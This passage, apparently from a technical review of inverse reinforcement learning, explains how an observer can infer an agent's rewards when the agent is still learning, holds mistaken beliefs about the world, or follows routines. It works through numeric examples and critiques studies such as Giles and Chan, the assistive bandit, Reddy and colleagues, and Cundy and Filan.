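At the end, the observer rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The simulated learners all go through the real agent's trajectories instead of choosing their own actions. They differ only in the rewards they assign to those trajectories.

In Giles and Chan's simplest example, action A leads to an apple with probability 1 − ε and to a banana with probability ε, and action B does the reverse. The observer sees two choices and their outcomes, and wants to know which fruit the agent prefers. Let the preferred fruit be worth 1 and the other −1, and let β be 1. A learner starts with no experience, so its first choice is random and gives no evidence of its preference. Suppose it chooses A and gets a banana. If it prefers apples, the value of A falls to −1 while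 B stays at 0, and it switches to B with probability 73%. If it prefers bananas, the value of A rises to 1 and it repeats A with probability 73%. A switch is therefore 2.7 times as likely if the agent prefers apples.

A stationary agent already knows the odds, so both of its choices are evidence, but this evidence weakens as ε rises and the actions matter less. The table shows how much two choices reduce the observer's uncertainty on average, where a reduction of 1 bit would remove all of it.

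| ε | Stationary agent | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.38 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.4 | 0.06 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.16 bits |

With ε = 0.5, the actions have no effect on the outcome. The stationary agent chooses at random regardless of which fruit it prefers, so its behaviour reveals nothing about its preference, however long the observer watches. The learner reveals its preference because it reacts to each fruit as if its choice had caused it. This evidence weakens with experience, because once the learner has tried an action 100 times, one more fruit changes the stored value by only about 0.01. The observer also has to see the fruit, because repeating and switching are equally likely under both preferences, so the actions alone would reveal nothing.

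### Rewards that shaping hides

Giles and Chan used four candidate reward functions, an original and three shaped versions of it, in an environment with four states and three actions. Because shaping doesn't change a stationary Boltzmann-rational agent's choices, an observer of such an agent could not tell the candidates apart. But an observer of a direct-evaluation learner with β = 5 became practically certain of the true reward within 500 trajectories.

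The observer succeeds because it knows the agent's starting values, so its success is consistent with Wiewiora's result that shaping a Q-learner's rewards is equivalent to changing its starting values. Suppose the agent above finds both fruits unpleasant, so that its preferred apple is worth −4 and a banana −6. These are the original rewards shaped by a potential of 5 before the choice and 0 afterwards. A learner that starts at zero tries A, gets an apple, and switches to B with a probability of 98%, because −4 is much worse than 0. A learner with the original rewards that starts by expecting 5 from each action does exactly the same, because an apple worth 1 lowers A to 1 while B stays at 5, and the gap is again 4.

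### Gridworlds and random environments

The next environment was a 5-by-5 grid with a hole and two reward squares. Each reward was a whole number from 0 to 4, which gives 25 candidate reward functions. The agent slipped sideways instead of moving in its chosen direction with probability ε, and Giles and Chan averaged the results for ε = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The Q-learner could reveal more than the stationary agent when β was 2, but the stationary agent revealed more when β was 10.

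More slipping made the stationary agent less informative, had little effect on the direct evaluator, and seemed to make the Q-learner more informative. Giles and Chan suspect that a Q-learner in a noisier grid converges more slowly and so changes its behaviour more often. The direct evaluator was most informative early on, when it had few past experiences and the observer could more easily link a change in behaviour to one of them.

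They also generated random environments with three to six states, two actions and 16 candidate rewards. An observer usually learned less about the reward from a single Q-learner trajectory than from a single stationary-agent trajectory, but learned more from the Q-learner in total, in most cases within the first 30 trajectories. A stationary agent keeps demonstrating the same policy, so more trajectories help only until the observer knows that policy well. A learning agent tries many trajectories, and its next choices show how rewarding each one was.

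### When the observer has the wrong model

In all these comparisons, the observer knew how the agent learned. Giles and Chan then gave the observer the wrong model in the grid with β = 2. Each of the 25 candidate rewards started with a probability of 4%. When the observer mistook a Q-learner for a stationary agent, the true reward's probability was still barely above 4% after 181 trajectories. The result was about as bad when the observer mistook a stationary agent for a Q-learner.

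The fruit example shows how such errors arise. Let ε be 0.2, and suppose an inexperienced agent that prefers apples happens to choose B, gets an apple despite the odds, and chooses B again. An observer who replays the agent's learning infers that it prefers apples, by 2.7 to 1. Because B usually leads to a banana, an observer who assumes the agent already knows how likely each fruit is infers that it prefers bananas, by 11 to 1.

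The early trajectories misled the observer most. Later ones fitted better because the learner was approaching the policy the observer expected, but the observer had already counted the early ones as evidence. Giles and Chan take this as a reason to let people practise before researchers record their demonstrations. That is sensible if the observer assumes a stationary agent, but if the observer can model the learning, the practice runs may be the most informative part of the data.

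Assuming the right type of agent but the wrong λ did less harm. When the agent's λ was 0.5, the inference ended with at least 20% probability on the true reward for every assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. The most mismatched values gave results about as poor as assuming a stationary agent. Giles and Chan call the inference mostly robust to a wrong λ, but a probability of 20% still leaves 80% on false rewards. Their score also doesn't distinguish a small error, such as inferring rewards of 4 and 1 instead of 4 and 2, from a mistake about which square is better.

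### Why the number of tries reveals the size of a difference

The replay method requires the observer to work out what the agent experienced. This is easy when each square or fruit always gives the same reward. It is much harder when the reward varies and only the agent sees it, as when someone enjoys one thriller and not the next. With 50 rewards that are each 0 or 1, there are about 10^15 possible histories, so the observer has to sample or group them.

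In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among fixed options with unknown average rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer who knows only that the agent has low regret may be able to identify only the best option. But Guo and colleagues show that an observer who knows the agent's rule for exploring can estimate how poor the other options are without seeing or simulating any rewards.

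One such rule is successive elimination. The agent tries all the remaining options in turn and drops an option when its average reward is more than 2C below the best average, where

C = √(2 log T / n).

Here T is the total number of choices and n is the number of times the agent has tried each remaining option. The margin 2C allows for bad luck and shrinks as experience accumulates. A very poor option falls outside it early, while a slightly worse one stays in much longer. Just before the agent drops an option, the difference between the averages is below 2C, and just afterwards it is above. Since one more try hardly changes 2C, the observer can estimate the difference as

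gap ≈ 2√(2 log T / n),

where n is now the number of times the agent tried the option before dropping it. Suppose a film-watcher makes 10,000 choices and drops horror after 300 films and comedies after 1,200. The logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so horror is about 0.50 worse than thrillers, and comedies are about 0.25 worse.

Guo and colleagues prove that the observer's expected error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent tries an option, and that no method can do much better. This is nearly as good as averaging the rewards, which the observer never sees. But a good learner rarely tries poor options. Under the standard rule, the number of tries grows only with log T, where T is the total number of choices, so halving the error at T = 10,000 would take about 10^16 choices. An agent that explores more gives the observer better estimates but has higher regret.

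The observer also has to know which rule the agent uses. Another common rule, upper confidence bound (UCB), always picks the option with the highest sum of average reward and C, calculated using that option's own n. Under UCB, the gap between the best option and a poorer one is the difference between their values of C when the agent last tries the poorer one before returning to the best. If the agent has watched 300 horror films and 8,000 thrillers by then, horror is only about 0.20 worse, instead of 0.50 under the earlier rule. If the observer knows the rule but not the constant inside C, it can still recover the gaps up to a common scale, for instance that horror is twice as far behind thrillers as comedy is.

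Knowing the agent's learning rule is realistic when the agent is a program that someone chose to run. Guo and colleagues used battery-charging data to simulate a UCB agent searching 20 charging methods for the one that gives the longest battery life. An observer could estimate the battery lives from the order of the agent's experiments, and the estimates improved as the agent ran more of them. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) studies inference from a single run of a related elimination algorithm, for problems with too many options to treat separately.

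People probably don't follow such rules exactly, and they often choose partly at random. Petriconi and colleagues analyse agents that pick an option more often if they think it is good or are unsure about it. Under their assumptions, the agent's uncertainty depends on how often it has tried each option and not on the rewards, so the observer can calculate it. If an agent chooses thrillers over comedies 84% of the time, the observer can then infer how much more rewarding it thinks thrillers are. In one version of the model, with both the noise and the initial uncertainty set to 1, the estimated difference in reward is 1 if the agent has tried each genre 3 times, and 0.4 if it has tried each 24 times. An observer using a Boltzmann model with a fixed β would infer the same difference in both cases.

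An observer who needs to know only which option is best can ignore the agent's exploration. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026) discard the early choices and imitate the later ones. They prove that the loss from following the resulting policy shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices, as it does for a learner that sees the rewards. The proof requires the agent to pick the best option more than half the time in every situation after the discarded period. They say that standard no-regret learners meet this condition, but low regret limits the total number of mistakes without restricting when they happen. The guarantee also doesn't cover how much worse the other options are.

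### Helping someone who is still learning

An observer can also learn what the agent wants by acting. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) models a person who suggests an option in each round and a robot that decides which option to take. The person then sees the reward, but the robot sees only the suggestions.

If the person already knows the rewards and usually suggests the best option, the robot can simply take the most frequent suggestion. Chan and colleagues prove that this can fail permanently when the person is still learning the rewards. Suppose someone knows that comedies are worth 0.5 to them but doesn't know that thrillers are worth 0.8 on average, and the first thriller they see is terrible. If they always suggest the genre with the higher average so far, they will suggest comedies every evening, the robot will agree, and they will never try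 another thriller. A robot that models the learning would put on a few more thrillers and see whether the suggestions change. Chan and colleagues also prove that a robot can lead the pair to the best option if it keeps trying every option, but less and less often, as long as the person suggests the option with the highest average so far more often than any other.

The main finding of "The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit" is that people who learn well on their own are not always the easiest to help. In the paper's setup, a person suggests an option each round, and a robot that can't see the rewards makes the final choice. When rewards are 0 or 1, a person following the "win-stay, lose-shift" rule repeats an option after a 1 and switches at random after a 0, so they never settle on the best option. But the robot can infer the last reward exactly from each suggestion, so in theory the two together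 can do as well as a perfect learner. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, they had a regret of 3.5, against 3.2 for the best unassisted learner. Across 12 learning rules, those whose first five suggestions revealed more about the best option generally had lower regret with help (correlation −0.82).

The robot has to interpret the suggestions correctly. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward over 50 rounds. The mostly greedy rule picks the option with the highest average so far, but occasionally picks at random.

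| How the person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes a mostly greedy learner | Robot assumes the person knows the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours uncertain options, with some noise) | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
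| Gittins index (near-optimal) | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed the person already knew the rewards did harm in four of the five cases. A robot that assumed the person was a mostly greedy learner helped everyone except the near-optimal learner, who had little to gain. But assuming the wrong kind of learner could also do harm, and mostly greedy learners lost about 2 points when the robot took them for Thompson samplers. Chan and colleagues found the robots' strategies by approximate optimisation, which explains why even the right model slightly hurt the near-optimal learner.

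None of these experiments involved human learners, whose reliance on stored values is disputed, and nobody has tested whether the replay method recovers a real person's reward. Giles and Chan's observer also knew β and considered at most 25 rewards. Giles and Chan suggest that future observers could infer the learning algorithm together with the reward, which would make the inference harder. Lawrence Chan, who co-authored both studies, reviews the assistive bandit paper in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. He still considers the need to model learning its main result, but thinks the setting may be too simple and that even a small test with human data would have made the paper much stronger. In a companion piece, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, he adds that nobody in AI safety has really built on the paper, mainly because such models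 of assistance were too hard to apply to large AI systems.

The bandit learners only have to learn how rewarding each option is, but someone operating an unfamiliar robot also has to learn how it responds to the controls. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) model how the operator's understanding of the robot changes with experience, and have the robot choose movements that help the operator learn to control it.

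## Agents that plan with a mistaken model of the world

An observer who knows that an agent is model-based and how reliably it picks the better action still does not know the agent's reward function or its beliefs about the world.

### A wrong belief or an unusual preference

Suppose a cyclist can ride to work over a drawbridge or by the ring road. The ring road takes 18 minutes. The bridge route takes 10 minutes if the bridge is down and 30 if it is up. The bridge is up 5% of the time, so this route takes 11 minutes on average. Each minute of travel reduces her reward by 1, she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and she can't see the bridge from the junction. She takes the ring road on 88% of days, so she must be choosing as if the bridge route took 20 minutes, 2 more than the ring road.

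She may believe that the bridge is up half the time, which would make the average 20 minutes. Or she may know the true figure but dislike the bridge as much as 9 extra minutes of riding. If q is the probability she gives to the bridge being up and d is her dislike in minutes, her behaviour fits every combination for which

10 + 20q + d = 20.

More days of the same kind only confirm this equation. The table shows how often she would take the ring road if she learned something new at the junction.

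| What she learns | Wrong belief (q = 0.5, d = 0) | Dislike (q = 0.05, d = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 88% |
| The ring road takes 3 minutes longer today | 27% | 27% |
| The bridge is down | Under 0.1% | 73% |

Delays on the ring road change her behaviour in the same way under both explanations, so observing them doesn't help us tell which is right. If a sign shows that the bridge is lowered, q is zero and her choice depends only on how much she dislikes the bridge.

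### Inferring beliefs, biases and preferences together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) infer an agent's beliefs, preferences and biases together. Their agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, such as whether a restaurant is open, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula. It may also discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward that is t steps away by 1 + kt, where k measures the agent's impatience.

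A hyperbolic discounter can change its mind on the way to a reward. Suppose a doughnut has a reward of 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café has a reward of 15, with discount rate k = 1. The doughnut shop is four steps away and the café six. At the start, their discounted values are 2.0 and 2.1, so the agent sets out for the café. If its path passes the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 at the door, while the café, two steps further on, is worth only 5. As in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, a naive agent stops for the doughnut and a sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

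The observer begins with a uniform prior over the unknowns and calculates how probable the observed path is under each combination. The resulting joint distribution shows which preferences go with which beliefs. In one example, the agent takes the long route to the café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. It may have been avoiding the doughnuts on the shorter route, or it may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The path suggests that it likes noodles if it was sure the shop was open, but is no evidence about noodles if it knew the shop was closed.

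In another example, the agent goes to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once. The model gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café, because temptation can explain all three trips. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the agent prefers doughnuts, and can explain the trip to the café only as noise.

The agents were invented, so they had no true preferences to check against, and Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. The paper gives a margin of 7 percentage points, which is about one standard error for 50 yes-or-no answers; a 95% margin would be twice as wide. The result is consistent with an even split, so it is weak evidence that people reason as the model does. But if people had just counted visits, nearly all of them would have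 chosen the doughnut shop.

Two other experiments show how much people's explanations depend on what they know about the agent's beliefs. In one, 120 people learned that the agent had accurate knowledge and saw earlier trips suggesting it preferred the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the other, 71 people saw one of the same two paths without this information and wrote their own explanations. They favoured explanations based on false beliefs and simple preferences over those based on temptation, and the model ranked the same three explanations highest for each path.

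Agreement with human judges doesn't show that the inferences are correct, since the model and the judges may make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues include the search for a different standard to test the inferences against among their priorities for further work.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

An observer can also infer the beliefs first and the reward afterwards. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) watch a person do tasks whose rewards are known, infer how the person thinks the world works, and then use those beliefs to interpret behaviour in other tasks. They assume that the person plans almost optimally given their beliefs, so they only need to learn the beliefs, whereas Shah and colleagues use known rewards to train a neural network to model the whole planner.

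Each task has its own known reward and its own Q-values, but the transition function the person believes in, T, is the same in all of them. The Q-values for every task must satisfy the Bellman equation with T in place of the real transition function. The observer adjusts T and the Q-values to make the person's actions as probable as possible under the Boltzmann formula, with a penalty for violating the Bellman equation. The observer can't learn T by recording which state followed each action, because that shows what happened rather than what the person expected.

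Watching a person attempt one task isn't enough to infer what they believe each button does. If the only task is to reach a certain flag, the observer can explain any button press by supposing that the person thought the button led straight to the flag. With several flags in different places, the observer has to explain the attempts to reach all of them with a single set of beliefs. The observer can also rule out beliefs in which a button has an effect that no real button could have.

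In the first simulations, a user moved around a 7-by-7 grid with mislabelled controls, so that the "left" button might move them down. The method inferred the user's beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks increased. The beliefs were easier to learn when the labels were wrong in the same way everywhere than when the errors varied from place to place. In another simulation, the user thought that the arrow keys set an object's speed and that the object had no inertia. In fact, the keys changed its speed and it kept moving. The method recovered both mistakes from 1,000 attempts at each of 49 targets.

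Reddy and colleagues then tried to infer unknown rewards from a user with mislabelled controls. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user knew what the buttons did, failed to learn the reward, but the same algorithm succeeded when it used the user's inferred beliefs. They also tested a variant of the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) that estimated the beliefs and the reward together, without known rewards. It did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. We would expect this difficulty from the cyclist's equation.

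A prior on how accurate the agent's model of the world is can make joint estimation more workable. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses such a prior to estimate the reward function and the agent's model together. Its method outperformed earlier ones on simulated robots. A strong prior that the cyclist is well informed would favour the explanation that she dislikes the bridge, even if that explanation is false.

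Reddy and colleagues tested their method on people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people played 45 rounds with an assistant's help and 45 without. The method inferred that they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. For each command, the assistant worked out where the craft would have gone in the slower game and chose the thruster that would come closest to that result in the real one. With help, players landed far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

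These results show that the inferred model was useful, but not that the players held the beliefs it describes. Someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly might also play as if the game were slower. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help such a player too. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who know the real rules may plan with simpler ones because the real ones are too hard to compute with. The human study also didn't test reward inference, since the assistant only inferred where the player wanted to go next.

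Rewards can also be known outside the laboratory. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could infer how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They concluded that the players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted.

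### What economists have proved

Economists usually separate preferences from beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's probabilities equal the real ones. The observer can then estimate the agent's beliefs from records of what happened. For the cyclist, the observer takes q to be 0.05 and infers a dislike of 9 minutes.

Without some such assumption, there are far too many unknowns. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, the agent's behaviour consists of 20 independent probabilities, two for each state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts 321 unknowns: one discount rate, 20 rewards and 300 beliefs about where each action leads. Only 270 of the beliefs are free, because probabilities sum to 1. The count assumes that the observer already knows the reward of one action in each state.

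Many IRL methods work directly from records of a state, an action and the next state, without estimating the transition function. This is convenient when the environment is too complicated to model. According to the review, these methods still assume rational expectations. They average over what happened after each action and treat that average as what the agent expected. Given records of the cyclist's rides, such a method would find the bridge up 5% of the time and infer that she dislikes it, even if she is merely misinformed about how often it is up. The method avoids errors in estimating the transition function, but it can't detect that the agent is wrong about it. Skalse and Abate proved that even a small error of that kind can matter.

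An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, proved that choices alone can sometimes reveal both beliefs and preferences. The simplest case is an agent with a deadline. Its choices in the last period depend only on its preferences, because there is no future left to have beliefs about. Its earlier choices depend on both, and the observer can work out the beliefs by comparing them with the final ones.

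Suppose someone decides in each of two years whether to work or stay at home, and their income is either low or high. Staying at home is worth 0 at either income, there is no discounting, and β is 1. In the last year, they work 50% of the time if their income is low and 95% if it is high. Under the Boltzmann formula, this means that working at a low income is worth the same in itself as staying at home, and that starting the last year with a high income is worth 2.30 more than starting it with a low one. In the first year, with a low income, they work 76% of the time, which implies that working is worth 1.15 more than staying at home. This extra value must come from the chance of a high income the next year. Since 1.15 is half of 2.30, they believe that working raises that chance by 50 percentage points.

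If the true effect is only 20 points, they are too optimistic. An observer who assumed rational expectations and saw only the first year would estimate the benefit of a higher income at 0.46 and attribute the remaining 0.69 to enjoying work.

The calculation depends on how much the observer assumes staying at home is worth. If staying at home is worth 1 more at a high income than at a low one, the last year's choices would be the same, but starting that year with a high income would be worth 3.30 more than starting it with a low one. The same first-year choices would then imply a belief of 35 points instead of 50.

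The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the discount rate, the distribution of the random part of the agent's utility, and the agent's beliefs about one action in at least one state. The agent's beliefs must also stay fixed, which rules out an agent that learns from experience. If the last period is missing from the data, the observer can instead use changes in behaviour as the deadline approaches, but this requires twice as many consecutive periods as there are states, so six periods for three income levels.

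An agent without a deadline may behave the same way every year, leaving the observer no changes in behaviour to use. In that case, An and colleagues require an additional variable that affects the reward linearly and that the agent predicts correctly, such as a feature of the wider economy. The observer must also know all the agent's beliefs about one action.

They applied their method to American survey data on women's decisions about work and estimated that women with low household incomes were too optimistic about their income rising. With correct expectations, women with low and medium incomes would work more and those with high incomes would work less. These estimates depend on the assumptions above, including that the women did not revise their expectations over time.

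*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a method for studying competing firms that may misjudge their rivals. The method requires knowing a firm's beliefs in two situations. Researchers who used it found that Burger King's beliefs were biased, and that assuming unbiased beliefs made competition look much less important than it was. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) considers people for whom paying attention takes effort. Even if their beliefs are wrong and unknown to an observer, the observer can recover part of their utility, but only some features of the rest.

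### Asking people what they expect

An observer can ask people about their beliefs instead of inferring them. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) reviews studies that combine people's choices with their stated expectations. One large American survey, for example, asks people for the percentage chance that they will live to 75.

People's answers about what they expect can change what an observer infers from their behaviour. An and colleagues cite research that compared people's survival expectations with official statistics and found that the differences led young people to save 30% too little. An observer who assumed that young people knew their true life expectancy might conclude that they were impatient.

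Mistaken beliefs can also reverse a decision about policy. Koşar and O'Dea describe a study of an American school district where parents could improve their child's chances by applying strategically. The researchers asked parents how likely they thought admission was, and many were wrong. Using these stated beliefs, the researchers found that families would be better off under a system that let parents simply list schools in their true order of preference. A planner who assumed rational expectations would have concluded that the change would make families worse off.

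Stated beliefs are imperfect evidence. When people are asked for probabilities, their answers cluster at 0%, 50% and 100%, and someone who answers 50% may only mean that they don't know. The observer also has to assume that people report their expectations faithfully, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem treats anything people say as more behaviour. Knowing what people believe now also doesn't show how their beliefs would change under a new policy.

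### Changing what the agent knows

The observer could separate the cyclist's beliefs from her preferences because the cyclist learned something from the sign at the junction that the observer also knew. Cao and colleagues' result about two different environments, from the first section, depends on the same condition, because the agent has to know how each environment works.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the observer chooses the environments in which it watches the agent. It first watches the agent in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable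 reward. It suits a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's weight is easy but skilled operators have limited time to give demonstrations.

The main proofs assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment as soon as the observer chooses it. If the agent doesn't, the guarantees still hold, with an additional error proportional to how suboptimal the agent's behaviour is. An operator who hasn't noticed that an object has become heavier would violate the assumption, so the observer should announce each change or allow time for practice.

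A change that the agent doesn't know about can still warn the observer that the agent's beliefs may be wrong. Suppose the drawbridge starts being up half the time and the cyclist hasn't heard. She still takes the ring road on 88% of days. An observer who assumes that she knows the odds would infer a dislike worth 9 minutes before the change and none after it. Her tastes may have suddenly changed, but it is more likely that her beliefs never matched the bridge's real schedule, or no longer do.

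## Agents that choose among options

Like the walker who stayed in the park when it started to rain, a commuter may choose only once, deciding at home to drive her usual way to work even if she knows a shorter one. Her routine need not come from stored values like those in the two-step task. She may have picked it by planning and then not planned again until she arrived.

### Choosing routines instead of actions

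Sutton, Precup and Singh gave the standard definition of an option in 1999. It has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent can start the option
- a policy, which chooses the agent's actions while the option is running
- a termination function, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state the agent reaches.

A single action counts as an option that always ends after one step.

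Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this structure into Bayesian IRL. They point out that someone crossing a city chooses between walking, a taxi and public transport, and may never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be fastest. An observer shouldn't conclude that this person likes sitting in taxis. Their agent applies the Boltzmann formula to options instead of actions. The Q-value of an option is the expected reward while it runs plus the value of the state in which it ends. The observer sees the actions but not the options, so it adds up the probabilities of all the option sequences that could have produced those actions:

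P(actions | R) = Σ P(actions | option sequence) · P(option sequence | R).

The first factor is the probability that these options produce exactly these actions, and the second is the product of the options' Boltzmann probabilities.

### A six-block drive to work

Suppose the commuter's drive from home to the office is four blocks by the main road. Her usual route is six blocks, with one across to the harbour road, four along it and one back. Three one-way side streets lead from the harbour road to the main road, and taking one doesn't change the length of her drive. She can see the harbour only from the last corner of the harbour road, so she misses the view if she takes a side street. Each block reduces her reward by 1, and β is 1. The observer initially thinks it equally likely that she values the view at 0 or at 3.

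One morning a driver takes her usual route along the harbour road. An observer who models the drive step by step sees four choices, one at home and one at each of three side streets. At home, she picks the harbour road with probability 12% if she is indifferent to the view and 73% if she likes it. At each side street, she stays on the harbour road with probability 50% if she is indifferent and 95% if she likes the view. Multiplying these gives 1.5% for an indifferent driver and 63% for one who likes the view, so the drive is 42 times as likely if she likes the view.

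Another observer knows that she also has the option "drive the usual way", which starts at home and ends at the office. At home she can now choose the main road, the first block of the harbour road, or the whole routine. Two option sequences could have produced the drive:

| How she came to drive this way | If indifferent to the view | If she likes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the routine | 10.7% | 42.2% |
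| Chose every block separately | 1.3% | 36.5% |
| Total | 12.0% | 78.7% |

The drive now favours the hypothesis that she likes the view by only 6.6 to 1, because passing the side streets is not evidence of what she likes if she was following a routine.

This difference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose she takes the usual way on 10 days out of 30 and the main road on the others. The step-by-step observer concludes that she likes the view, by about 900,000 to 1, while the observer who allows for the routine concludes that she is indifferent, by about 800,000 to 1. Neither model predicts that she takes the usual way on exactly a third of days, but the explanation that comes closer is different in each.

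The example uses optimal Q-values, but Cundy and Filan's Q-values account for the agent's future mistakes, which gives routines a further advantage. If wrong turns would add two blocks on average to the main road, and she never makes one on her usual way, the two routes are equally good. She would then choose her routine as often as the main road even if she didn't care about the view.

### A taxi driver and a Wikipedia game

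Cundy and Filan first tested their method on a simulated taxi in a 5-by-5 grid. The driver picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and receives a reward of 20 for delivering them to another. Each move carries a penalty of 1, except that up to five squares may be penalty-free to enter, and the observer has to find out which. The driver's routines are useful but not ideal. For example, a driver who knows the way to a workplace next to one landmark might reach the landmark by driving to work first.

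Both kinds of observer saw five of the driver's trajectories. The observer who knew the routines remained confident in the true reward. The step-by-step observer became more convinced with each trajectory that the true reward was wrong, because it had to explain each detour as a preference for certain squares.

The second test used data from people playing Wikispeedia, an online game in which players start at one Wikipedia article and try to reach another by clicking links. The observer sees the first few clicks and must identify which of two articles is the target. The other article is chosen at random from those equally far from the player's current page, so guessing would be right half the time. Cundy and Filan gave their simulated player options for navigating to the articles that appeared most often in past games, such as "United States" and "Europe". The model fitted best with about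 150 of these options. It identified the target 66% of the time on average, compared with 62% for a model without options. Adjusting the noise parameter β in the model without options made almost no difference to its fit, so this could not make up for leaving the options out.

This is a fairly strong kind of test, because the players were human and the game had told them their goal. But the gain was only four percentage points, and an earlier method with hand-designed features, largely based on the text of the articles, still did better. The model's Q-values also assume that players know every link in the network, when they see only the links on the current page. A player who doesn't know the links may sensibly head for a well-connected article such as "United States". Some of the 150 options may therefore have produced the gain by making up for this false assumption.

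### Options that the observer can see

Inference is easier if the observer knows which option is running. *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Lee and Hwang, 2019) assumes that the demonstrations record this. It infers a separate reward function for each option by assuming that the option's policy and termination rule are both optimal.

Suppose an option has one adjustable parameter, a driver's speed, and the driver chooses 50. If that is her best speed, a tiny change in speed should have no effect on her expected reward. This first-order condition gives linear equations that the reward must satisfy. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, as do rewards for which 50 is the worst speed. The second-order condition rules these out by requiring expected reward to fall on both sides of 50. Of the remaining rewards of a given overall size, Hwang and colleagues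 choose one for which expected reward falls most steeply, using an approximation to keep the calculation manageable.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on a grid of four rooms and on a car too weak to drive straight up a hill. The car had two handmade options, one for gaining speed in the valley and one for driving to the top. In both tasks, a new agent learned faster from the inferred reward than from the original one. With noise-free demonstrations, the agent in the car task needed only one round of learning. The inferred reward is a shaped reward that already includes the long-run consequences of each action, so an agent can learn from it with little planning. Faster learning therefore doesn't show that the method found what the demonstrator valued.

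The optimality assumption would also be a problem in the commuter example. If "drive the usual way" has its own reward function and its policy is optimal, that function must make the six-block route worthwhile. The method would attribute her detour to a preference she has only while following the routine, whereas Cundy and Filan allow the routine to be suboptimal.

Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, do not assume that demonstrations are optimal. Teams of robot boats play capture-the-flag, and a person controls each boat by pressing keys for options such as "attack", "guard" and "retreat", whose policies the researchers wrote in advance. From 50 games, the researchers trained one network to choose options as the person had, and another to imitate the boats' low-level movements. Against a standard opponent, the network that chose options won 99 of 100 games, and the one that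 imitated movements won 2.

To infer a reward, they had the first network play with 50% to 100% of its option choices made at random. They assumed that games with more random choices were worse, and discarded any pair of games in which the score or result contradicted this. They then trained a reward function to give the better game in each pair a higher total reward, with additional terms that made reward rise over a won game and fall over a lost one. The inferred reward followed the true score closely, even for games better than any in its training data. D-REX, an earlier method that ranks games only by their randomness, was much less accurate.

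Crowley and colleagues also ran three games with real boats on the Charles River, with one win, one loss and one draw. They take these games as evidence that the inferred reward is accurate, but the boats used the network that imitated the human player, which was never trained on that reward. The method relies on the game's score to check its rankings, so it infers what the game rewards, which may differ from what the player enjoys. It would infer much the same reward for a player who loved chasing opponents and didn't care about winning.

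| | Cundy and Filan | Hwang and colleagues | Crowley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which options exist | Known, or drawn from a short list | Known | Seven, written by the researchers |
| Which option is running | Unknown | Labelled in the data | Known from the key pressed |
| How good the options are | May be poor | Optimal | May be poor |
| What the observer infers | One reward function | One reward function per option | One reward function |

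### Mice whose goals may switch

Behaviour can also fall into segments because the agent's goals change. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), thirsty mice roamed a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points, one of which gave water. A mouse that runs to the water and then back to the entrance might be following two routines, or it might be choosing each turn individually while its goal changes from drinking to going home.

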